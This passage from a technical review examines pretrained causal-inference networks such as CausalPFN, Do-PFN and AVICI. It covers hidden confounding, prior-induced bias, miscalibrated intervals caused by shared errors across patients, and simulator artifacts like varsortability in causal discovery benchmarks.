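| Synthetic, no hidden confounder | 0.515 | 0.557 | 0.586 | 0.563 |
| Job training, simulated outcomes | 0.478 | 0.528 | 0.482 | 0.652 |
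| ACIC 2016 | 0.638 | 0.239 | 0.857 | 0.519 |
| Binary instrument | 0.422 | – | 0.523 | 0.427 |
| Continuous instrument | 0.579 | – | 0.675 | 0.516 |
| Front-door | 0.847 | – | 1.274 | 0.889 |

Most of the gaps are small compared with the spread between datasets, which is typically 0.15 to 0.35. Do-PFN did worst relative to CausalFM in the front-door test, where information about the setting can help a model most. But the synthetic tests seem to have been generated in the same way as CausalFM's training data. On ACIC, which other people designed, CausalFM did worse than both CausalPFN and the X-learner.

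In the ACIC row, CausalPFN's error is 0.239, but Balazadeh and colleagues, who developed it, reported 0.92 on what should be the same ten datasets. The X-learner's error hardly differs between the two papers (0.52 and 0.60), so a change of scale can't explain the gap. Until someone reconciles the two CausalPFN numbers, neither is good evidence of how it ranks on ACIC.

### Two worlds behind one table

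We can't tell from any of these scores whether a training prior should include hidden confounders. The argument is easiest to follow with two columns of data, a treatment $T$ that can take any value and an outcome $Y$. $U$ and all the noise terms below are independent standard normal variables.

In world A, there is no confounding and each unit of $T$ raises $Y$ by 0.5:

$$T = N_1, \qquad Y = 0.5\,T + \sqrt{0.75}\,N_2.$$

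In world B, $T$ has no effect at all, and a hidden confounder $U$ drives both columns:

$$T = \sqrt{0.5}\,U + \sqrt{0.5}\,N_1, \qquad Y = \sqrt{0.5}\,U + \sqrt{0.5}\,N_2.$$

In both worlds, each column has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between the columns is 0.5. Because the data are Gaussian, these values fully determine their distribution, which is therefore the same in both worlds.

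As with equivalent graphs, no table can change the relative probability of the two worlds. If a simulator draws them equally often, a perfectly trained network returns a mean effect of $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.25$ at any sample size, which is wrong in both worlds. If the simulator draws world A nine times out of ten, the network returns 0.45.

Theorem 4.3 of Ma and colleagues generalizes the example. Take a setting in which the effect is identifiable, such as the back-door setting, and a training prior that also includes systems that violate its assumptions but produce the same kind of data. The proof has three steps:

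1. As the table grows, the posterior concentrates on the systems that generate exactly the observed distribution.
2. All of those systems make the table equally probable, so their relative weights stay as they were in the prior.
3. The estimate therefore converges to the prior-weighted average of their effects.

If violating systems have a share $w$ of that weight and their average effect is $\bar e$, while the true effect is $e$, the limit is $(1-w)\,e + w\,\bar e$. This equals $e$ only if $w = 0$ or $\bar e = e$. The theorem assumes that the errors do not cancel to give $\bar e = e$, but they could. For example, we could add a world C that is as common as world B, in which the effect is 1 and a hidden confounder lowers the correlation to 0.5. The average would then be 0.5, which is correct in world A only because the errors from B and C cancel.

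Balazadeh and colleagues proved a matching result for CausalPFN. Its estimates converge to the true effects for almost every system in a training prior if and only if the effects in that prior are identifiable. Both results are reasons to keep hidden confounding out of the prior unless the effects are still identifiable in that setting.

Restricting the prior does not help a scientist in world B, however. A back-door model would return 0.5 there, and its confidence would grow with every row. The theorem is about getting the right answer when the assumptions hold, not about how often they hold. If the two worlds are equally likely, answering 0.25 always gives a squared error of 0.0625, while answering 0.5 gives 0 half the time and 0.25 the other half, an average of 0.125. The mixed prior is therefore better for someone who is unsure in the same proportions as the simulator, but few scientists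 will know what those proportions are.

The example also depends on Gaussian noise. With non-Gaussian noise, $Y - 0.5T$ would still be independent of $T$ in world A but generally not in world B. Restrictions on the equations can thus leave clues in the data about which world they came from, just as they can for the direction of an arrow. Robertson and colleagues suggest that such "causal traces" explain why Do-PFN beat the other methods even in their hidden-confounder case.

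### Wide answers, partial graphs and bounds

Robertson and colleagues do not claim that Do-PFN can identify every effect. They want its output to stay wide when the data do not determine the effect. In the hidden-confounder case, the output was wide and its intervals contained about the right share of outcomes. In the identifiable cases, the intervals were slightly too wide.

This reply is right in principle, but Do-PFN outputs a distribution of *outcomes*, and individuals' outcomes vary a lot even when the effect is known exactly. In the two earlier worlds with $T = 1$, the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.87 in world A and 1 in world B. The 50:50 mixture has a standard deviation of 0.97, which makes it narrower than the correct distribution for world B. A 95% interval from the mixture would contain about 96% of outcomes in world A and 94% in world B, so it would pass a calibration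 test. But a scientist could not tell from its width that the effect might be zero. A distribution of the effect itself would make that obvious, because it would put half the probability at 0 and half at 0.5.

Ma and colleagues also object that if the prior allows confounding of any strength, any effect is compatible with the data and the posterior may be too wide to be useful. Developers who allow only weak confounding are making an assumption about the scientist's field, and they should state it.

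*Use What You Know* (2026) describes pretrained causal models that let a scientist narrow the answer by supplying partial knowledge of the causal graph at inference. How much this helps depends on which part of the graph she knows. Knowing that $T$ came before $Y$ doesn't distinguish world A from world B, because neither has an arrow from $Y$ to $T$. Knowing that a coin toss decided $T$ rules out world B, and the answer becomes 0.5. In a larger table, it might be enough to know that some covariate is a mediator, since adjusting for it as if it were a confounder would remove part of the effect. Supplying a wrong arrow would make the model give a wrong answer with high confidence.

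Sensitivity analysis, which Ma and colleagues recommend when the assumptions of a setting are in doubt, asks for less. The scientist states how strong a hidden confounder could be, and the method returns the range of effects that remain possible. For the two-column table, let $a$ be the correlation between $T$ and the hidden confounder, and let $b$ be the confounder's own effect on $Y$. The observed correlation is the true effect plus $ab$, so

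$$\text{effect} = 0.5 - ab.$$

If neither $a$ nor $b$ can exceed 0.3 in size, the effect lies between 0.41 and 0.59. $ab$ must reach 0.5 to explain away the whole correlation, as it does in world B, where $a$ and $b$ are both 0.71. A scientist may well know whether any unmeasured factor in her field is that strong. Amortized sensitivity analysis (May 2026) uses a pretrained network to compute such bounds for a stated strength of hidden confounding. More rows will not narrow the range below the width set by that strength. If the scientist picks 0.3 because it gives a publishable range, the bounds are no more reliable than that guess.

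### When the confounders are all in the table

*Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem that remains even if the table contains every confounder. The team includes developers of both CausalPFN and CausalFM.

When a simulator draws the treatment and outcome equations separately, the two rarely rely on the same covariates, so strong confounding is rare in the training data. A network trained on such data learns that the raw difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people is usually close to the true effect, and its estimates are biased towards that difference. Melnychuk and colleagues call this prior-induced confounding bias.

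They measured confounding as the ATE minus the raw difference in mean outcomes. In the toy hormone example, that is 1 − (−3.8) = 4.8 percentage points. They then drew 512 datasets of 10,000 rows each from the training priors of TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM. For all three models, the confounding values clustered tightly around zero.

One would expect enough data to overrule the prior. With some very flexible priors this never happens. With smoother ones the bias does fade, but it can fade more slowly than the interval narrows, and then the interval closes in on the wrong number. Suppose the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of rows and the bias only with the fourth root. If the bias is half a standard error at 100 rows, it is 1.6 standard errors at 10,000 rows, and the coverage of a 95% interval falls from 92% to 65%. (These rates are only an illustration. Melnychuk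 and colleagues say that the exact size of the bias cannot be computed for a PFN.)

Their remedy, a one-step posterior correction, leaves the network's weights alone. It needs $\mu_1(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$, the expected outcomes with and without treatment for a person with covariates $x$, and $\pi(x)$, that person's chance of treatment. For one draw of these functions from the posterior, and with equal weight on each of the $n$ people, the corrected effect is

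$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[\mu_1(x_i) - \mu_0(x_i)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{T_i - \pi(x_i)}{\pi(x_i)\,(1-\pi(x_i))}\,\big(Y_i - \mu_{T_i}(x_i)\big).$$

The first sum is the uncorrected estimate. The second adds the prediction errors of treated people, each divided by that person's chance of treatment, and subtracts the errors of untreated people, each divided by that person's chance of no treatment. People therefore count for more if their treatment, or lack of it, was unlikely. Repeating the calculation with new draws and random weights on the people gives a corrected posterior.

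The hormone example shows how the correction works when a model ignores wealth altogether, which is an extreme case of the bias. The model predicts a risk of 6.6% for every woman on therapy and 10.4% for every woman off it, so its uncorrected estimate of the effect is −3.8 points. Well-off women have an 80% chance of being on therapy, and the others have a 20% chance. Among women on therapy, the true risk is 5% for the well-off, 1.6 points below the prediction, and 13% for the others, 6.4 points above it. Weighting makes each group count for half, so the average error is +2.4 points. The same calculation for women off therapy gives −2.4 points. The correction is therefore 2.4 − (−2.4) = 4.8 points, which changes the estimate from −3.8 points to the true effect of +1 point.

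With large samples, the corrected estimate is right if either the outcome predictions or the treatment probabilities are right, because the remaining error depends on the product of their errors. But the correction can use only the variables in the table. If nobody recorded wealth, every woman appears to have a 50% chance of therapy, the prediction errors average zero in both groups, and the estimate stays at −3.8.

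Applying this to a PFN takes some extra work because the correction requires draws of whole functions, while a PFN gives a separate distribution for each person. These distributions do not show whether the errors for different people are independent, and so largely average out, or all go in the same direction. Melnychuk and colleagues recover whole functions with martingale posteriors. This technique draws an artificial data point from the model's predictions, updates the predictions as if the point were real, and repeats this 100 times to get one function.

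TabPFN is the only model they considered that predicts both outcomes and treatment probabilities. They combined CausalPFN with TabPFN's treatment probabilities, but could not use CausalFM because it returns a distribution of individual differences. They left out Do-PFN, arguing that it overestimates uncertainty, but this is a fault only if the scientist can rule out hidden confounders.

On simulated data with strong confounding, the corrected posteriors were often the closest to the large-sample distribution of a standard estimator that uses the same kind of correction. Correction also helped TabPFN on 77 ACIC datasets with ten runs each, where one of its two corrected versions came closer than both uncorrected versions in 71% of runs. CausalPFN gained little. Its single uncorrected version came closer than both corrected versions in 54% or 40% of runs, depending on a setting that controls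 the width of its posterior, compared with 33% expected by chance. Melnychuk and colleagues suggest that there was little bias to remove, because the ACIC datasets have about as much confounding as the training priors, and that CausalPFN may already have learned to adjust for confounding from training on both outcomes for every simulated person.

Above roughly 5,000 rows, the error remaining after the correction began to grow again relative to the standard error. Melnychuk and colleagues trace this to TabPFN's estimates for people whose chance of treatment is close to 0 or 1, where dividing by a small probability magnifies any mistake. They consider current PFNs useful mainly for medium-sized datasets.

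## CausalPFN's error bars on clinical and benchmark data

CausalPFN returns an average effect with a 95% credible interval, and Balazadeh and colleagues described the model's uncertainty as calibrated. Doctors need calibrated intervals because an estimate alone doesn't show whether the effect could be zero. In 2026, two groups tested the intervals on data with known effects and found that they missed the true effect far more than 5% of the time, even though the data included every confounder.

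### Two scenarios from patient records

In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026) built simulators from two public medical datasets. The first came from a trial of the drug indomethacin, but the treatment they studied was a cut in the muscle around the pancreatic duct, which the trial had not randomized. The outcome was inflammation of the pancreas, which 13.5% of the 570 patients developed. The second dataset covered 2,260 breast cancer patients in Rotterdam, with chemotherapy as the treatment and death or recurrence within five years as the outcome. The true average effects were about 6 and 10 percentage points in size.

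The researchers reduced each confounder to two values, such as younger or older, and grouped patients by their combination of values. This gave 14 patient profiles in the first scenario and 98 in the second. To simulate a patient, the program drew a profile at its frequency among real patients, then a treatment at the rate for real patients with that profile, then an outcome at the rate for that profile and treatment. Nothing outside the table influences who gets treated, and every profile has some chance of either treatment, so the assumptions behind CausalPFN hold by design.

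The comparison methods were two standard procedures, G-computation and inverse probability weighting, each run once with logistic regression and once with TabPFN. G-computation fits a model of the outcome, predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment, and averages the differences. Inverse probability weighting weights each patient by one divided by the estimated probability of the treatment that patient received, then compares the treated and untreated groups. The intervals for these methods came from the bootstrap, which repeated the whole analysis on 599 random resamples of the patients.

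The table shows the percentage of 95% intervals that contained the true effect, over 1,000 simulated datasets per column.

| Method | Indomethacin, n = 200 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | Rotterdam, n = 200 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 76.3 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 67.1 | 69.7 | 67.6 |
| Logistic g-computation | 94.5 | 94.7 | 94.5 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| Logistic weighting | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 75.1 |
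| TabPFN weighting | 94.3 | 94.7 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 91.1 |
| TabPFN g-computation | 83.9 | 85.7 | 88.1 | 75.4 | 83.6 | 86.4 |
| TabPFN T-learner | 91.7 | 91.7 | 93.7 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 91.5 |
| No adjustment | 76.8 | 47.8 | 19.0 | 74.8 | 50.8 | 19.7 |

Coverage for logistic g-computation stayed close to 95% throughout, although the model left out the interactions between variables in the simulated data. The scenarios probably favour it, because confounders with only two values can't have curved effects that a simple model would miss. Conventional methods can also fail, as logistic weighting did in the larger Rotterdam samples. TabPFN did well with weighting and worse with g-computation. A single predictive model can rely too little on the treatment column, which shrinks the estimated effect towards zero. The T-learner, which fits a separate model for each treatment group, recovered much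 of the lost coverage.

### Off-center and too narrow

An interval can miss the true effect because it is centered in the wrong place or because it is too narrow. To distinguish these causes, Mourao and colleagues computed bias-eliminated coverage, the share of intervals that contain the average of the method's estimates, whether or not they contain the true effect. If bias were the only problem, this share would be about 95%.

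In the indomethacin scenario with 1,000 patients, CausalPFN's 95% intervals contained the true effect 54.3% of the time and the mean of its own estimates 84.2% of the time. Bias therefore accounts for most of the shortfall, but the intervals are also too narrow. CausalPFN's estimates were off by 3.1 percentage points on average and had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Covering that variation 95% of the time takes an interval 8.8 points wide, but CausalPFN's intervals averaged 6.5 points. Estimates from logistic g-computation had the same standard deviation, and its intervals averaged 9.1 points.

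The bias also explains why coverage got worse with more data. CausalPFN's average error stayed near 3 points at all three sample sizes, while the average interval width fell from 14.2 points to 6.5. In the Rotterdam scenario, the main problem was that the intervals were too narrow. With 1,000 patients, eliminating the bias raised coverage only from 67.6% to 73.7%. The estimates had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so the intervals needed to be 16 points wide, but they were only 9.1 points wide.

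In both scenarios, CausalPFN's average error had the same sign as the unadjusted comparison's but was smaller, about half the size in the indomethacin scenario. Prior-induced confounding bias would produce this pattern, though Mourao and colleagues did not test for it. That bias would not explain the narrow intervals.

### Errors that patients share

Schulman, Bynum and Wald (2026), in *Unit-Level Aggregation Breaks Coverage in Causal Foundation Models*, traced the narow intervals to how CausalPFN's code averages over patients, a step that has little to do with the network. CausalPFN outputs a separate distribution for each patient's expected effect. To get an interval for the average effect, the code draws one value per patient independently and averages the draws. It repeats this many times and takes percentiles of the averages.

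Suppose that, after seeing the data, two causal systems are equally likely. In one, the treatment raises every patient's outcome by 2 points, and in the other it does nothing. The correct distribution for any single patient's effect puts half the probability on 0 and half on 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the code draws an effect independently for each of 100 patients, the average of those draws will be close to 1, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 and contains neither of the possible average effects, 0 and 2. The code should instead draw a *system* and use it for all 100 patients, so that each average is either 0 or 2.

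In this example, the interval for the average effect is useless even though the distribution for each patient's effect is exactly right. All the patients' effects depend on the same uncertain causal system, so an estimate that is too high for one patient tends to be too high for the others, and averaging over more patients does not remove this shared error.

The same reasoning gives a formula for coverage. Let $e_i$ be the error for patient $i$, let $\sigma^2$ be the mean squared error for one patient, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors for two patients, defined as the mean of $e_i e_j$ divided by $\sigma^2$. Squaring the average error over $k$ patients gives $k$ squared terms and $k(k-1)$ cross terms, so

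$$\mathbb{E}[\bar e^2] = \frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\rho\right].$$

CausalPFN leaves out the cross terms. Let $m$ be the variance that it reports for one patient divided by the actual mean squared error, so that $m = 1$ means the individual intervals have the right width on average. The model then reports a variance of $m\sigma^2/k$ for the group's average. The ratio of reported to actual squared error is

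$$R = \frac{m}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 *reported* standard deviations to each side, which is $1.96\sqrt{R}$ actual ones. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the reported variance is about the same in every dataset, coverage is

$$C(k) = 2\Phi\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(k-1)\rho}}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

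On the ACIC 2016 datasets, which have 4,802 rows each, Schulman and colleagues measured $m = 1.63$ and $\rho = 0.02$. For a single person, $R$ is 1.63 and the formula gives 99% coverage, so the individual intervals are somewhat too wide. For 100 people, the denominator is 2.98 and coverage is 85%. For the full sample, the denominator is about 97, $R$ is 0.017, and the interval extends only a quarter of an actual standard deviation to each side. Coverage should be 20%, which matches the results: the interval contained the true average in 8 of 40 datasets.

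Coverage drops below 95% when $R$ drops below 1, which happens once the group is larger than

$$k^* = 1 + \frac{m-1}{\rho} = 1 + \frac{0.63}{0.02} \approx 32.$$

Schulman and colleagues observed the drop at 30 people. Even a correlation of 0.02 can matter in a sample of 4,802 people, because the sample contains 11.5 million pairs of people.

Coverage for small groups stays above 95% only because the individual intervals are too wide. As a result, CausalPFN's optional calibration step, which adjusts the spread of the individual distributions to the dataset, made the full-sample interval less reliable. That interval contained the true value in 8 of the 40 ACIC datasets with calibration, compared with 18 without it.

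### Six benchmarks

Schulman and colleagues ran the same test on IHDP and on four fully simulated designs, using 40 datasets for each. The last two columns show coverage for the full-sample average, with the calibration step on.

| Benchmark | Rows | $m$ | $\rho$ | Coverage from the formula | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-A | 1,000 | 35.13 | 0.077 | 81% | 82% |
| Friedman | 1,000 | 11.75 | 0.033 | 75% | 70% |
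| IHDP | 747 | 5.43 | 0.042 | 58% | 60% |
| Hill-B | 1,000 | 1.42 | 0.004 | 72% | 53% |
| Kang–Schafer | 1,000 | 1.43 | 0.019 | 41% | 30% |
| ACIC 2016 | 4,802 | 1.63 | 0.020 | 20% | 20% |

The formula works well on four benchmarks but is too optimistic on Hill-B and Kang–Schafer, possibly because one $m$ and one $\rho$ cannot describe 40 varied datasets. Hill-A has the highest error correlation but the best coverage, because its individual intervals are far too wide. The accuracy of individual estimates is also a poor guide to the reliability of the interval for the average. On Kang–Schafer, CausalPFN's individual estimates were among its most accurate, but its interval for the average contained the true value only 30% of the time.

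$\rho$ can come from bias as well as from uncertainty about the causal system. Bias here means that the model errs in the same direction for many people at once. It accounts for all of the correlation in Hill-A, Friedman and Kang–Schafer, because each uses one fixed formula for the effect in all 40 datasets. The formula that uses $\rho$ counts both sources together, whereas bias-eliminated coverage removes the average bias. Shared uncertainty is a plausible reason for the narrow intervals in the two clinical scenarios, but nobody has measured $m$ and $\rho$ there, so how much of the shortfall it explains is unknown.

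Tests on simple simulated data could easily have missed the problem. Schulman and colleagues also ran CausalPFN on a family of simulated systems with three covariates, and full-sample coverage stayed between 93% and 96% as the number of rows grew from 125 to 2,000. The denominator in the formula rose from 6 to 47 over that range, but the individual intervals happened to become too wide at nearly the same pace, with $m$ rising from 7 to 40, so the two errors canceled.

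### Predicting a group's average jointly

A scientist who knew $m$ and $\rho$ could widen the interval. When Schulman and colleagues did this in four test settings, coverage came to 93% in each. But measuring $m$ and $\rho$ requires the true effects, and the correlation can't be calculated from the individual distributions. A correction has to model the patients together. The martingale posteriors of Melnychuk and colleagues do this separately for each new dataset, whereas Schulman and colleagues trained a network in advance to do it.

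CausalPFN's weights stay frozen, and a small added network, called a head, reads its internal output for every patient. The head comes in two versions. The conditional neural process also takes the group as input and returns a normal distribution for the group's average effect. The latent neural process draws 16 random numbers that stand in for the unknown causal system, computes every patient's effect from that draw, averages the effects, then repeats this with a new draw. Each head was trained on about five million simulated datasets with known effects. The training loss included the error on group averages, which penalized a head for reporting too narrow a distribution for a group.

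Across the 240 datasets in the six benchmarks, the full-sample interval contained the true average 90% of the time with the conditional head and 89% with the latent head, compared with 53% for CausalPFN's own interval. The heads' extra training could explain the gain, so Schulman and colleagues tested the same heads but combined their outputs for single patients as if the errors were independent. Coverage fell to 25% with the conditional head and 52% with the latent head, so most of the gain comes from treating patients jointly.

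Overall coverage was near 90%, but it varied considerably between benchmarks. On ACIC 2016, the heads' coverage was only 71% and 78%, even though their intervals were five to six times as wide as CausalPFN's. On Kang–Schafer, it was 100% and 98%, which suggests the intervals were wider than necessary. The heads' estimates for individuals were also less accurate than CausalPFN's on three of the six benchmarks, with nearly twice the error on Hill-B. Joint prediction also does not correct any bias.

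The heads learn interval widths from simulated systems, so the repair depends on a training prior as much as the original model does. In a separate experiment with small networks trained from scratch, coverage was lowest in two situations: when treatment probabilities were more extreme than in training, and when the group consisted of the patients with the largest true effects.

*MediPFN* (Bo and Hu, 2026), which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through a mediator, corrects its intervals in a related way. One of its networks learns from simulated tables how far the estimate tends to be from the truth, in units of its standard error. Bo and Hu then widen the intervals as needed to cover the intended share of effects in a separate set of calibration tables. The method is 59 times faster than the bootstrap but, as with the previous correction, a scientist can rely on the calibration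 only if her data resemble those tables.

### Intervals from the scatter of real outcomes

Researchers can also use a pretrained network without relying on its own uncertainty. In *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026) used TabPFN only to predict outcomes and treatment probabilities. They then put these predictions into doubly robust estimators, which apply the same kind of correction as the one-step method of Melnychuk and colleagues. In the simplest of these estimators, the standard error is the standard deviation of the patients' contributions to the corrected estimate, divided by the square root of the number of patients, so it reflects how far real outcomes scatter around the predictions.

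In Weckstein and colleagues' harder simulation, four confounders influence treatment and outcome, but the analyst sees only distorted versions of them. With 1,200 rows, intervals based on TabPFN covered the true effect 93% of the time. The best conventional combination of models reached 69% and ordinary regression reached 5%, which suggests that logistic regression succeeded in the clinical scenarios largely because they were simple. Weckstein and colleagues also simulated 35 settings with the ACIC 2016 design, using 1,000 people per dataset. TabPFN had the lowest average error in all 35, and its coverage was not significantly below 95% in at least 94% of them. However, each setting had only 50 datasets, so the significance tests could miss a moderate shortfall.

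These figures depend on cross-fitting, which splits the patients into groups and predicts for each group from the data of the others. Without it, TabPFN's coverage at 200 rows was 66% even in an easy scenario, and cross-fitting raised it by 27.5 points. The table TabPFN uses to predict a patient's chance of treatment normally includes that patient's actual treatment, which TabPFN largely copies in small samples. The predicted probabilities then move towards 0 and 1, which makes the weights in the correction meaningless.

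Doubly robust intervals need no bootstrap, so they are also faster to compute. Mourao and colleagues had judged TabPFN too slow for routine use because 599 bootstrap rounds took up to four and a half hours per dataset. Weckstein and colleagues needed about 30 seconds on a laptop to get the cross-fitted predictions for 1,200 rows.

Every simulation in these studies, clinical or not, gave the methods data on all the confounders. An unrecorded confounder would shift the center of an interval without widening it enough to compensate.

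## AVICI and the gap between simulated and measured genes

A gene simulator can misrepresent more than the confounders. It has to imitate both the chemistry through which genes regulate each other, which biologists only partly understand, and the instruments that count gene products, which lose much of the signal. Lorch and colleagues, who introduced AVICI in 2022, argued that knowledge of a field may be easier to put into a simulator than into a statistical method. To simulate genes, they used SERGIO, which Dibaeinia and Sinha published in 2020. On SERGIO's simulated cells, AVICI found causal arrows where conventional methods found almost none. The only laboratory data they tested it on were protein measurements, and its results were little better than a graph with no arrows.

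### Training on simulated cells

AVICI's input is a table with one row per cell and one column per gene, plus markers for any genes that an experimenter knocked out. Its layers alternate between columns and rows, as CSIvA's do. The network then keeps the largest value of each internal feature across all rows, which leaves one vector per gene. From that vector it computes two more, $u_i$ for gene $i$ as a cause and $v_i$ for the same gene as an effect. The probability of an arrow from gene $i$ to gene $j$ is

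$$P(i \to j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\tau\,u_i \cdot v_j + b)}},$$

where $\tau$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training. The probability is high when the cause vector of $i$ and the effect vector of $j$ point in similar directions. The order of the cells makes no difference, and reordering the genes only reorders the output.

Lorch and colleagues trained one model on data generated from linear equations, one on data from smooth nonlinear equations and one on simulated gene data. Each has 4.2 million parameters and took about four days to train on eight graphics cards.

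To make a training table for the gene model, a program draws a random graph of 2 to 50 genes, and SERGIO simulates the cells in two stages. The first stage produces clean gene activity. Master regulators, the genes with no causes in the graph, have constant production rates. Every other gene's production rate depends on its causes through a nonlinear curve. Gene products decay, and random noise disturbs the whole process. SERGIO takes one snapshot of the system in steady state for each cell. Cell types differ in the production rates of their master regulators.

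The second stage simulates measurement noise. A few genes get unusually high readings, the total count varies from cell to cell, and a large share of the readings drop to zero. Dibaeinia and Sinha had calibrated these kinds of noise on real datasets from several sequencing technologies.

### Changing the simulator's settings

Lorch and colleagues then tested the gene model on data that differed from its training data in several ways at once. Training used random graphs, five cell types and noise from one sequencing technology. The shifted tests used pieces of the known regulatory networks of *E. coli* and baker's yeast, ten cell types, noise from three other technologies, and more extreme rates of decay and interaction. The tests of the linear and nonlinear models had similar shifts, with new types of graph and heavy-tailed noise. Every test table had 30 variables and 1,000 rows. In the tests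 with interventions, half the rows came from interventions, or about 17 cells per knocked-out gene.

The table gives average F1 scores.

| Test data | AVICI, familiar settings | AVICI, shifted settings | Best conventional method, shifted settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, observational | 0.828 | 0.672 | 0.548 |
| Linear, with interventions | 0.948 | 0.819 | 0.736 |
| Nonlinear, observational | 0.838 | 0.618 | 0.476 |
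| Nonlinear, with interventions | 0.927 | 0.707 | 0.409 |
| Genes, observational | 0.064 | 0.000 | 0.078 |
| Genes, with knockouts | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.092 |

With knockouts, AVICI's gene model did about as well on shifted data as on familiar data. Lorch and colleagues explain that AVICI is better at finding causal links around highly connected genes, which are common in the real networks and rare in some of the random ones. With 100 genes, the model's F1 score fell to 0.172.

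Without knockouts, the gene model's F1 was zero because almost none of the true arrows got a probability above one half. But a randomly chosen true arrow still got a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one 68% of the time, compared with 90% when the model had knockout data and about 50% for conventional methods. A biologist could use such a ranking to choose candidates to test, but not the graph that comes from a cutoff of one half.

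The gene model's probabilities were also well calibrated on the shifted data, with an average gap of about 0.02 between predicted and actual frequencies. But good calibration alone doesn't show that a model distinguishes real arrows from false ones. If 5% of the 870 possible arrows among 30 genes are real, a model could be perfectly calibrated by giving every arrow a probability of 5%.

Lorch and colleagues describe their models as highly robust to distribution shift, but their gene tests changed SERGIO's settings while still using SERGIO to simulate the data. The familiar and shifted tests used the same kind of production curve. In both, cell types differed only in their master regulators, so all the variation between types started at the top of the graph. A model could learn to use that regularity to find the top of the graph, and it would be misled by a tissue in which cell types differ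 in other ways. The shifted tests took their bacterial and yeast graphs and their noise calibration from biology, but SERGIO still determined how one gene affected another.

### Sorting columns instead of inferring causes

Simulators can also leave accidental clues to the causal order. In the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$, let $X_1$ have variance 1 and let each effect be twice its cause plus independent noise with variance 1. The variances are 1, $4 \times 1 + 1 = 5$ and $4 \times 5 + 1 = 21$, so sorting the columns by variance gives the causal order. In laboratory data, the variances depend on the units. If $X_1$ is a length, switching from meters to centimeters multiplies its variance by 10,000 and moves it from first to last in the sorted order.

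*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) measured how common this clue is with a score called varsortability. The score is the share of directed paths on which the last variable has a higher variance than the first. A score of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a causal order, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. In linear systems with weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, a common choice for benchmarks, varsortability averaged above 0.94.

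They then wrote a deliberately naive algorithm, which sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On raw simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, well-known methods that find a graph by gradient descent. When the researchers standardized the variables, the naive algorithm could only guess the order, and NOTEARS also did far worse. Sorting worked on nonlinear data too. In one test, graphs built by sorting on variance implied the wrong effect of an intervention for an average of 7.6 pairs of variables, compared with 59.5 for a random order. The problem had already affected a 2019 competition on simulated climate data, where ordinary regressions on the raw values beat causal discovery algorithms.

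Lorch and colleagues knew of this work and standardized the data for AVICI's linear and nonlinear models. Standardizing does not remove every clue, however. Let $R^2$ be the share of a variable's variance that a linear regression on all the other variables explains. Changing the units has no effect on it. In the chain:

- $X_1$ has $R^2 = 4/5 = 0.80$.
- $X_2$ has neighbors on both sides, which leave only 0.2 of its variance of 5 unexplained, so $R^2 = 0.96$.
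- $X_3$ has $R^2 = 20/21 = 0.95$.

The first cause is still easy to identify. In a longer chain with the same weights, sorting by $R^2$ puts every variable in the right place except the last two, which come out in reverse order.

In *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) built an algorithm that sorts variables by $R^2$ and tested it on 1,000 standardized datasets of 20 variables each. The equations were linear with Gaussian noise, so independencies alone could not determine the direction of every arrow. When $R^2$ closely followed the causal order, the algorithm beat PC and did at least as well as FGES, a conventional search method. On graphs where a few variables have most of the links, it beat both in all but the least favorable datasets.

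The same paper proves that $R^2$ approaches 1 along a long chain if the average logarithm of the weights' size is positive. AVICI's linear model could have learned this clue, because the weights in its training systems were between 1 and 3 in size, with an average logarithm of 0.65. The shifted tests probably contained the clue too, because they drew weights from two ranges with average logarithms of 0.16 and 1.08.

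### A correct posterior under a narrow prior

A network that uses the $R^2$ pattern may be computing the exact posterior under its training prior. After standardization, the three-variable chain is described by two correlations, 0.89 between $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 0.98 between $X_2$ and $X_3$. To produce the same correlations with unit noise, the reversed chain needs weights of 4.47 and 0.44, and the fork $X_1 \leftarrow X_2 \to X_3$ needs weights of 2 and 4.47. A simulator that draws weights with magnitudes between 0.5 and 2 never generates either system, so the correct posterior under its prior is 100% for the original chain, even though the three graphs are Markov equivalent.

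Suppose the simulator instead draws weights uniformly between 0.1 and 5 in size and makes the three graphs equally likely. With unlimited data, the posterior is 27% for the original chain, 13% for its reverse and 60% for the fork. These shares depend on how often each graph's random weights produce correlations close to the two observed ones. The earlier certainty therefore came entirely from the range of weights, which someone had probably chosen for convenience. If a laboratory's system were the reversed chain with weights of 4.47 and 0.44, a network trained on the narrow range would return the original chain with full confidence and get every arrow wrong.

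### Redesigned generators

*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues, 2024) removes the pattern by standardizing each variable before using it to generate the next. In the chain, $X_2$ is rescaled to variance 1 before the program doubles it and adds noise to get $X_3$. Both correlations are then 0.89. The $R^2$ values are 0.80, 0.89 and 0.80, which sets the middle variable apart but doesn't show which end comes first.

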